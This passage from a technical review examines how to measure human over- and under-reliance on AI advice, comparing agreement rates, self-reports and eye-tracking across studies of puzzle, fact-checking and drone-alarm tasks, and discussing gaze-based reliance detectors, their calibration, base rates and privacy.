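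*Gaze-based detection of mind wandering during audio-guided panorama viewing* reports a within-person correlation of 0.49 between how much people's minds wandered and how often they answered incorrectly. Reassuringly, a second analysis using each person's averages gave a similar result.

Even a correct analysis may find only weak correlations between behaviour and self-report. *Same same, but different*, a study of tasks that measure cognitive biases, notes that behavioural tasks record performance, whereas questionnaires record people's reflections on it. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* adds that many laboratory tasks produce large differences between conditions but small ones between people. This was certainly true of the perfect AI, with which nearly everyone had an agreement rate close to 1, leaving little variation for gaze or self-report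 to explain.

### Comparing agreement with the unaided baseline

The practice trials show how well people did alone, which makes it easier to interpret their agreement with the AI. The table gives the share of squares that participants got right:

| | Alone, in practice | Perfect AI | Medium AI | Poor AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy trials | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Hard trials | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

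The perfect AI is always right, so agreement with it equals accuracy, and both were 0.98 on easy and hard trials. On easy trials, people would have done just as well alone, so their near-perfect agreement is no evidence that they relied on the AI. On hard trials, they scored 0.49 without the AI, which is no better than an almost empty grid would score. The correct answer always had seven white squares, and participants were told the colour of the top-right square, so filling in only that square would score 8 out of 16. The rise from 0.49 to 0.98 on hard trials is strong evidence that they used the AI's suggestion.

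*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a similar comparison to estimate how often people accept advice when they haven't given a first answer. It compares people who received advice with a control group who didn't, and divides the change in their decisions by the largest change possible:

acceptance = (agreement with AI − agreement without AI) / (1 − agreement without AI)

For the hard trials with the perfect AI, this gives (0.98 − 0.49) / 0.51, or 96%. For the easy trials it gives −100%, which is meaningless because people had almost no room to improve. *Beyond AI advice* sets negative rates to zero, but this inflates the average. If the true rate is zero and random error makes half of the estimates +20% and half −20%, the average becomes 10%.

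The baseline of 0.49 may be too low, since it comes from one practice trial per person. People with the poor AI scored 0.75 on hard trials even though half of its squares were wrong. They may have improved with practice or picked up useful hints from the AI. One participant, for example, kept the AI's orientation but chose the colours independently. Cao and Huang found no learning effect over the ten main trials, but their test didn't include the practice trials. If people could have scored 0.75 alone by then, acceptance of the perfect AI's suggestions would still be 92% (0.23 / 0.25), but the AI would have improved accuracy by only 23 percentage points instead of 49. A final block without AI would have shown how well people could do alone after practice.

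The drop in agreement from 0.98 to 0.55 is also weak evidence that reliance changed, for the same reason as with the drivers who ignored the beeps. Someone who solved every puzzle correctly without the AI would agree with the perfect AI on 100% of squares and with the poor one on 49%.

How often participants repeated the poor AI's errors is more informative. Cao and Huang don't report this, but their averages give a range. Participants matched the AI on 55% of squares, and it was right on only 49%, so at least 6% of all squares were shared errors. Each shared error beyond that 6% implies another square that the participant got wrong and the AI got right. Since participants got only 16% of squares wrong in total, shared errors made up at most about 11% of squares. Participants therefore repeated between about 11% and 21% of the AI's errors, some of them probably by coincidence. They sometimes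 relied on the AI too much, but they were far from copying it blindly.

With the medium AI, the agreement rate is almost useless for measuring over-reliance, because a participant who copied every suggestion would score 1 and one who corrected all four of the AI's errors would score 0.975. The group's main problem was under-reliance. On hard trials they got 84% of squares right, but would have got 97.5% right by copying the AI. Cao and Huang suggest that the AI's occasional errors made people cautious.

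*Eyes Can't Always Tell* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had a better baseline because its main experiment included trials without AI. Each of the 54 participants read 12 claims with supporting evidence and judged whether each claim was true. They saw correct AI advice for four claims, incorrect advice for four and no advice for four. They were right 78% of the time without advice, 77% with correct advice and 82% with incorrect advice, and none of these differences was significant. So they agreed with the incorrect advice 18% of the time, but they would have made the same mistakes about 22% of the time without it.

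The advice had no detectable effect on participants' answers, but it did affect their confidence and gaze. Average confidence rose from 5.2 out of 7 without advice to 5.9 with correct advice and 5.8 with incorrect advice. Participants also fixated less often on the claim and evidence with correct advice than with none. They may have relied on the AI for reassurance, or to save effort, without letting it change their answers. An overseer who relies on an alarm this way may do no worse until a difficult case needs a closer look.

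### Reading the measures together

The next table applies this to the drone task. "Agreement" means accepting alarms, "self-report" means saying one relied on them, and "checking" means looking at the video before deciding. "High" and "low" are relative to other people using the same alarm.

| Agreement | Self-report | Checking | Rival explanations | What would decide between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
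| High | High | Low | The user over-relies on the alarm, or checking isn't worth the time | The share of alarms that are true, and the costs of checking and of each error |
| High | High | High | The user confirms alarms against the video, or looks but defers to the alarm anyway | Whether the user rejects false alarms after looking |
| High | Low | High | The user decides from the video and happens to agree, or underestimates the alarm's influence | The user's decisions in the same windows without the AI |
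| High | Low | Low | The user had already seen the fault, or follows the alarm without realising or admitting it | Gaze in the seconds before the alarm |
| Low | High | High | The user treats the alarm as a cue to look, or claims to rely on it because the employer expects it | Whether the user finds faults faster with the alarm than without it |
| Low | High | Low | The user's rating refers to relying on silence, or to earlier alarms | Separate ratings for alarms and silence, and how often the user scans between alarms |
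| Low | Low | High | The user catches false alarms, or misreads the video and rejects true ones | The share of true alarms that the user rejects |
| Low | Low | Low | The user ignores the alarm, or can tell from the telemetry that it is false | Whether the user accepts true alarms more often than false ones |

Outcomes alone can hide over-reliance like that in the first row, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* warns. The fourth row may be more serious, because a user who doesn't realise they follow the alarm has no reason to change.

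### The case for and against a combined score

A supervisor with 30 operators might reasonably prefer one reliance score to three separate measures. Averaging the measures can also reduce error, as averaging questionnaire items does.

The three measures correlate too weakly for a combined score to work well. In the block task, gaze share correlated at 0.19 with agreement and at about 0.34 with self-report. If agreement and self-report correlate at about 0.3, the average correlation is 0.28, and the reliability formula for questionnaires gives the combined score a reliability of about 0.54. That might be enough to compare large groups, but not to decide which operator needs retraining.

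A combined score can also hide what the supervisor most needs to know. One such score would be the average of three percentages: alarms accepted, self-reported reliance, and alarms handled without looking at the video.

| | Alarms accepted | Self-report | Handled without looking | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User L | 90 | 20 | 90 | 67 |
| User M | 50 | 90 | 60 | 67 |

User L follows nearly every alarm without checking and doesn't seem to know it. User M reports relying heavily on the alarms but rejects half of them. L probably needs to see a record of their own decisions, while M may only have misunderstood the question about reliance.

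It also isn't obvious whether a longer look at an alarm should raise or lower the score, since people may look longer either when they accept the alarm or when they check it. Raees and Papangelis add that combining objective and subjective measures doesn't necessarily predict reliance better, since people may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

Sun and colleagues trained models to predict from people's gaze whether they reported high or low mental effort. Adding each person's background, experience with AI and general trust in technology raised one model's accuracy from 64% to 73%. But the relationship between gaze and self-reports varied with whether the AI's advice was correct, incorrect or absent. When an alarm sounds in a control room, nobody knows yet whether it is correct, so a model can't adjust its estimate for this.

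Prediction accuracy can also be misleading. Sun and colleagues cite several models that classified 79% of decisions correctly as evidence that gaze contains robust information about whether a decision is correct. But participants were right about 79% of the time, so a model that always predicted "correct" would have done about as well.

A combined score is easiest to justify when it predicts something specific, such as whether an operator will accept the next false alarm. The researcher can insert known false alarms and use the results to estimate how much weight each measure should get and whether more gaze on the alarm should raise or lower the score. The researcher can then test whether the score predicts new operators' responses better than the average acceptance rate does. Three separate figures are more useful for describing how someone relies on an alarm, ideally with the person's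 unaided performance beside them.

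## Detecting over- and under-reliance from gaze during the task

Researchers can measure agreement only after the user has decided, and they usually collect self-report ratings even later. By then, a drone may have landed unnecessarily or kept flying with a failing rotor. Gaze data are available before the user decides. If a rotor alarm sounds and the user looks straight from the alarm to the "land" button, the system could suggest, before the user clicks, that they check the video.

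The simplest gaze-based method uses a fixed rule and no model of reliance. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested such a rule with 25 military students who played commanders protecting a convoy. A message or a blinking red box appeared if a student did not look at the relevant part of the map display within three seconds of a crucial change. Students performed better with these cues than without them, and 88% did not notice the cues. But the comparison condition had no cues, so the benefit may have come from having cues and not from timing them by gaze. A third condition that cued every change would have separated these two explanations.

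A fixed rule can detect that a user has not looked at the video, but a user who glances at it for only a fifth of a second before landing the drone would still pass. Researchers train a statistical model to estimate how far a user is relying on the alarm.

### Building a detector

For the drone task, the work goes roughly like this:

1. **Choose the label.** The researcher decides what the model should predict, such as whether the user will accept a false alarm.
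2. **Choose a cut-off.** If the prompt is to appear one second after the alarm, the model may use only what happened in that second.
3. **Compute the features.** These could include dwell time on the video so far and the number of transitions between the alarm and the video.
4. **Train the model** on alarms for which the label is known.
5. **Test it** on people whose data played no part in the training.
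6. **Set a threshold and choose a response.** The system might open the video beside the alarm whenever the estimated probability of over-reliance is above 40%.

The cut-off must balance the risk of interrupting too early against the risk of acting too late. In the seven-fixation example, the user first looked at the video 590 ms after the alarm appeared. A detector with a 500 ms cut-off would record only a look at the alarm, and might interrupt someone who was about to check the video. A later cut-off reduces this risk, but the most informative gaze may come too late to use. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, a model using every gaze feature had 75.1% accuracy in predicting which image people would choose. The last fixation alone gave 76%, and the first fixation was no better than chance.

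If a short delay is harmless, the system doesn't need prediction. It can wait until the user clicks "land", check whether they have looked at the video since the alarm, and ask for confirmation if they haven't. Prediction is worthwhile mainly when the action must take effect immediately, or when users have started to confirm everything by reflex.

How the system responds to over- or under-reliance matters as much as detecting it. For over-reliance, opening the video automatically disrupts the user little, but blocking the "land" button could be dangerous if the rotor really is failing. Under-reliance is harder to deal with. A user who has watched the video for eight seconds may be wasting time or may have seen something odd, and a message telling them to hurry would be bad advice in the second case.

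### Predicting agreement halfway through a puzzle

Cao and colleagues reanalysed the block-puzzle data to see how early they could predict reliance. They first looked at how much each person's reliance varied from trial to trial. The AI's accuracy affected the variation in agreement and self-reported reliance, but not in gaze share (p = 0.964). The average standard deviation of agreement was 0.05 with the perfect AI, 0.14 with the medium one and 0.18 with the poor one.

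Some of this difference would arise even if nobody's reliance varied. The poor AI got between 31% and 75% of the squares right, depending on the trial, so the agreement rate of a person who ignored it and solved every puzzle correctly would vary between the same figures. Self-reported reliance, by contrast, had a larger spread for the medium AI (1.92 points) than for the poor one (1.13).

They then trained linear regression models to predict final agreement from gaze, progress on the task and answers to a short questionnaire. Halfway through the task time, the *mean squared error* (the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual agreement) was 0.036 on new trials from known users and 0.031 on 90 trials from nine new users. Taking the square root and multiplying by the 16 squares in the grid gives a typical error in squares:

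| Share of task time elapsed | Error for new users | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.061 | 4.0 squares |
| 10% to 40% | about 0.050 | 3.6 squares |
| 50% | 0.031 | 2.8 squares |
| 100% | 0.024 | 2.5 squares |

The largest improvement comes at 50% of the way through the task, when the researchers added *initial agreement*, the share of squares that already matched the AI's suggestion. This was by far the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for how often people shifted their gaze to the AI's grid. That is unsurprising, since squares that match halfway through will usually still match at the end. Initial agreement can't be measured when a user is deciding whether to land a drone, because there is no half-finished answer to compare with the AI's suggestion.

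Cao and colleagues were surprised that the error was fairly low even at 0%, before the model had any behaviour to work with. The experiment's averages and spreads suggest why. Always guessing the overall average agreement, 0.82, would have given an error of about 0.06, so the model at 0% was probably no better than that guess. Guessing the average for each person's AI group would have given an error of 0.023 plus whatever came from differences between people with the same AI. That could easily match the halfway model, and a company normally knows roughly how accurate its own alarm is.

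The test was also easier than real use would be. The researchers chose the features using all the trials, including those they later tested on. Each model also received the elapsed time as a fixed share of the trial's total duration, which a running system can't know until the trial is over. This information is useful because quick trials tended to end in higher agreement. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would have to estimate the user's progress instead.

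Even a perfect version of this model would predict agreement with the AI, not over-reliance on it. As the researchers also point out, 100% agreement is appropriate with the perfect AI but indicates over-reliance with the poor one. They suggest combining the forecast with estimates of how likely the AI and the user each are to be right.

### Detecting reliance on drone alarms

Wu and colleagues addressed this problem most directly with RelEYEance, a gaze-based model of reliance on AI alarms in drone monitoring. Gaze patterns related to verification distinguished between appropriate reliance, over-reliance and under-reliance, and affected how well people did the task. In a second user study, the model reliably detected over- and under-reliance while people were still working. The researchers propose using it to trigger messages.

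Distinguishing over-reliance from under-reliance is more useful to an overseer than predicting agreement, because the two failures call for opposite prompts. The second study also matters, because a model that fits one group of people well can fail with another.

How useful such a detector is depends on where its labels come from. If a researcher labels users as over-reliant when they spend less than half a second looking at the video, then trains a model whose features include dwell time on the video, the model will be almost perfectly accurate, even for new people, because the label is calculated from one of its features. That accuracy is not evidence that the people it flags accept more false alarms than anyone else. Cao and colleagues' second model is circular to a lesser degree, because it used gaze in the first half of the task to predict gaze share over the whole task, which includes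 that first half.

A link to performance helps, because performance isn't a gaze measure. Labels from outside the gaze data are better still:

- **Inserted false alarms** show whether the user accepts wrong output, although someone who checks carefully and misreads the video gets the same label as someone who never looked.
- **Recall probes** show whether the user took in the video, but only for the few alarms that a probe follows.
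- **The user's own explanations** can show why they looked. *Attune* (2026) presents a tool with which people who had monitored several robots on video labelled their gaze shifts as proactive or reactive. One explained a shift with "I just wanted to check how Robot 2 was doing".

Participants reconstructed these explanations with the help of an AI-generated summary, which may have influenced what they remembered. No single label is good enough, but a detector that predicts two or three labels is much more convincing than one that predicts only a dwell-time rule. Wu and colleagues have put their code and data online for other researchers to start from.

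### Good advice, bad advice and no advice

A detector also has to work when the AI is wrong, because that is when a prompt is most useful. The fact-checking experiment by Sun and colleagues gives reason for concern, although it predicted mental effort, confidence and correct answers rather than reliance. They trained seven types of model, either on all the claims together or separately on claims with correct advice, incorrect advice and no advice. They tested each model on one participant whose data had been left out of training, and repeated this for all 54 participants.

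Sun and colleagues conclude that the pooled models did not generalise consistently across the three conditions. The evidence is clearest for mental effort. *AUC* is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen high-effort trial above a randomly chosen low-effort one, so 0.5 is chance level. For six of the seven types of model, the AUC was between 0.62 and 0.68 when they were trained and tested on claims without advice, but only 0.52 to 0.60 on claims with correct advice. Each participant judged four claims of each kind, so a shortage of training data doesn't explain the drop. People probably read differently when they have an answer to rely on.

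The evidence is weaker for confidence. A random forest model was 65% accurate when trained on all claims and 71% accurate when trained only on claims with correct advice, but its AUC was 0.67 both times. Accuracy may have risen only because high ratings were more common with correct advice and therefore easier to guess.

One remedy is to train a separate model for each condition and switch between them. Sun and colleagues tried this, but for mental effort the switching model was no more accurate than the pooled one with any of the seven types. Switching also required information about whether the advice was correct, which no system has when an alarm sounds.

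Studies of AI alarms should report a gaze-based detector's performance separately for true and false alarms. If 90% of the alarms in the test are true, a detector could fail on nearly all the false ones and still have a good overall score.

### New people and a baseline without gaze

People have stable gaze habits, such as short fixations or frequent looks at the telemetry. Suppose user L nearly always accepts alarms unchecked and user B almost never does. If the researcher splits the data at random, the training and test sets will both contain alarms from both users. A model can then score well by using fixation length to distinguish L from B, which is useless for a new user. The researcher should therefore keep all of each person's data in either the training set or the test set, as Sun and colleagues did.

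When a model is tested on new users, the number of people in the test set matters more than the number of trials. Cao and colleagues' halfway model had a lower error for new users than for familiar ones. One would expect the reverse, and with only nine new users, the difference may well be due to chance.

The detector should also beat a model that has no gaze data. Sun and colleagues trained such models on only the participants' answers to the background questions. When predicting whether an answer was correct, models using gaze alone had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.62, and models using the background questions had AUCs between 0.58 and 0.64. Gaze did not beat the background questions in any of the seven types of model. Background questions also predicted mental effort more accurately than gaze in five of the seven, although combining the two generally worked best.

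For the drone task, a fair baseline would include how often the user accepted earlier alarms, how long they have taken so far, whether they have opened the video, and how many other drones need attention. All of this is already in the log. If adding gaze data doesn't improve on this baseline, the company doesn't need to buy an eye tracker.

### When over-reliance is rare

A detector of over-reliance is itself an alarm, so it too can give mostly false prompts when the base rate of over-reliance is low. If users over-rely on 50 of 1,000 alarms, and the detector flags 80% of these cases and 10% of the others, it produces 40 correct prompts and 95 false ones. About 70% of the prompts then go to users who were not over-relying.

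Whether that is acceptable depends on the costs. In the earlier example, where half of the alarms were true, checking the video saved an average of 3 points compared with landing at once. Suppose every prompt costs half a point in distraction, and users who need a prompt follow it half the time. The next table compares this detector with the same one at a stricter threshold:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
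|---|---|---|
| Over-reliant cases flagged (of 50) | 40 | 30 |
| Other cases flagged (of 950) | 95 | 19 |
| Share of prompts that are false | 70% | 39% |
| Points saved by extra checks | 60 | 45 |
| Points lost to distraction | 67.5 | 24.5 |
| **Net effect** | **−7.5** | **+20.5** |

The more sensitive setting is slightly harmful, and the setting that misses 20 of the 50 cases is better. With these values, a prompt is worthwhile only if the probability of over-reliance, p, is above one in three, because p × 0.5 × 3 has to exceed 0.5.

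Applying that rule requires a *calibrated* detector, meaning that, for example, over-reliance occurs at about 40% of the alarms to which the detector assigns a 40% probability. Researchers often train detectors on equal numbers of over-reliant and other cases, because rare cases are hard to learn from, but the resulting probabilities are far too high for ordinary work. To correct them, researchers multiply the odds by the real odds of over-reliance. An estimate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If over-reliance occurs at 5% of alarms, the corrected odds are 4 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.21, or a probability of 17%, which is too low to justify a prompt. The correction assumes that over-reliant users look at the same things in the experiment as they do at work.

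The base rate of over- and under-reliance is also lower when the AI is better. Cao and colleagues estimated that in 7% of trials with the perfect AI and 32% with the poor one, people ended up with a less accurate answer than the AI's suggestion or their own first few squares. A company that improves its alarm will therefore see a larger share of false prompts unless it also adjusts the threshold.

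### Adapting the display instead

Another approach is to estimate what the user knows rather than whether they over-rely. Klößner and colleagues are developing this for their four-drone dashboard. Their software records what the user presumably believes about each of the 32 readings. When the user looks at a reading, the software updates that record, while the recorded beliefs about the other readings gradually become wrong as the drones move.

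The software learns when to highlight a reading by *reinforcement learning*, trying many actions and keeping those that earn a higher score. At every step, it loses points for the gap between the user's beliefs and reality, weighted by importance, and a further 500 for each highlight on display. It loses 100 points per step for a failed rotor that the user doesn't know about, so highlighting the rotor for one step raises the score only if it shortens the time the user is unaware by more than about five steps.

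The software has so far been tested only with simulated users, and a model of visual attention determines where they look next. In these preliminary trials, it often highlighted a failed rotor and removed the highlight once the simulated user had looked, but it sometimes failed to highlight a critical situation. Its behaviour depended heavily on the gaze model and on the size of the highlight penalty. The software is also built on the assumption that anyone who looks at a reading knows its value, which the air traffic experiments give good reason to doubt. The researchers plan to test it with real users.

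Gaze-triggered cues also have to reach someone who is looking elsewhere. In a follow-up to the convoy experiment, 35 people completed two missions, one with visual cues alone and one that added beeps and spoken messages (Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar, 2026, *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR*). They performed better with sound. The simulated command centre had four large displays, and a commander facing one of the others can miss a blinking box on the map.

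### Privacy

An eye tracker that runs all day collects far more data than detecting over- or under-reliance requires. The recordings may show when an operator is tired or distracted, or how often they glance at a colleague. A manager could use this data to rank staff, even though where people look may depend more on their eyesight or the screen layout than on their diligence.

The company can avoid much of this by processing gaze on the operator's own workstation and keeping only the result, such as whether the operator looked at the video before landing. It should delete the raw data within seconds, tell operators what the system records and promise in writing not to use the data for discipline. A research project may need to keep more, but it can ask for consent separately, and refusing should not affect anyone's job.

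Using personal data to improve predictions requires particular caution. Sun and colleagues' background questions included demographics such as age and gender. A detector that uses these answers might interrupt one operator more often than another for identical behaviour because they differ in age. An operator's own past decisions are a fairer basis for prediction.

### Learning to look in the right places

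Once users know that the system prompts them when they skip the video, they can stop the prompts by glancing at it. They needn't be cheating. Someone who is tired of interruptions may fall into the habit without ever deciding to. Suppose inserted false alarms show the following before and after a company introduces prompts:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms after which users look at the video | 40% | 95% |
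| True alarms accepted | 90% | 90% |
| False alarms accepted | 50% | 48% |

Over-reliance has almost vanished as measured by gaze, but users' decisions have hardly changed. A detector trained on the old data will now miss most over-reliance, because looking at the video no longer distinguishes careful users from careless ones.

Requiring a longer look would probably make users look longer without checking more carefully. It is better to keep inserting occasional false alarms and judge the prompts by whether users reject more of these alarms. Leaving the prompts off during randomly chosen shifts would also show whether any improvement comes from the prompts or from practice.

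Prompts can also make people rely on the AI too little. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024), which proposes exercises to test whether people over-rely on AI at work, warns that those who fail may over-correct and reject good output. Others may switch to AI tools that nobody monitors. The paper recommends discussing the purpose of each exercise with users afterwards. It would also make sense to talk to operators who get many prompts, since they may have a good reason for not looking at the video, such as a feed that takes six seconds to load.
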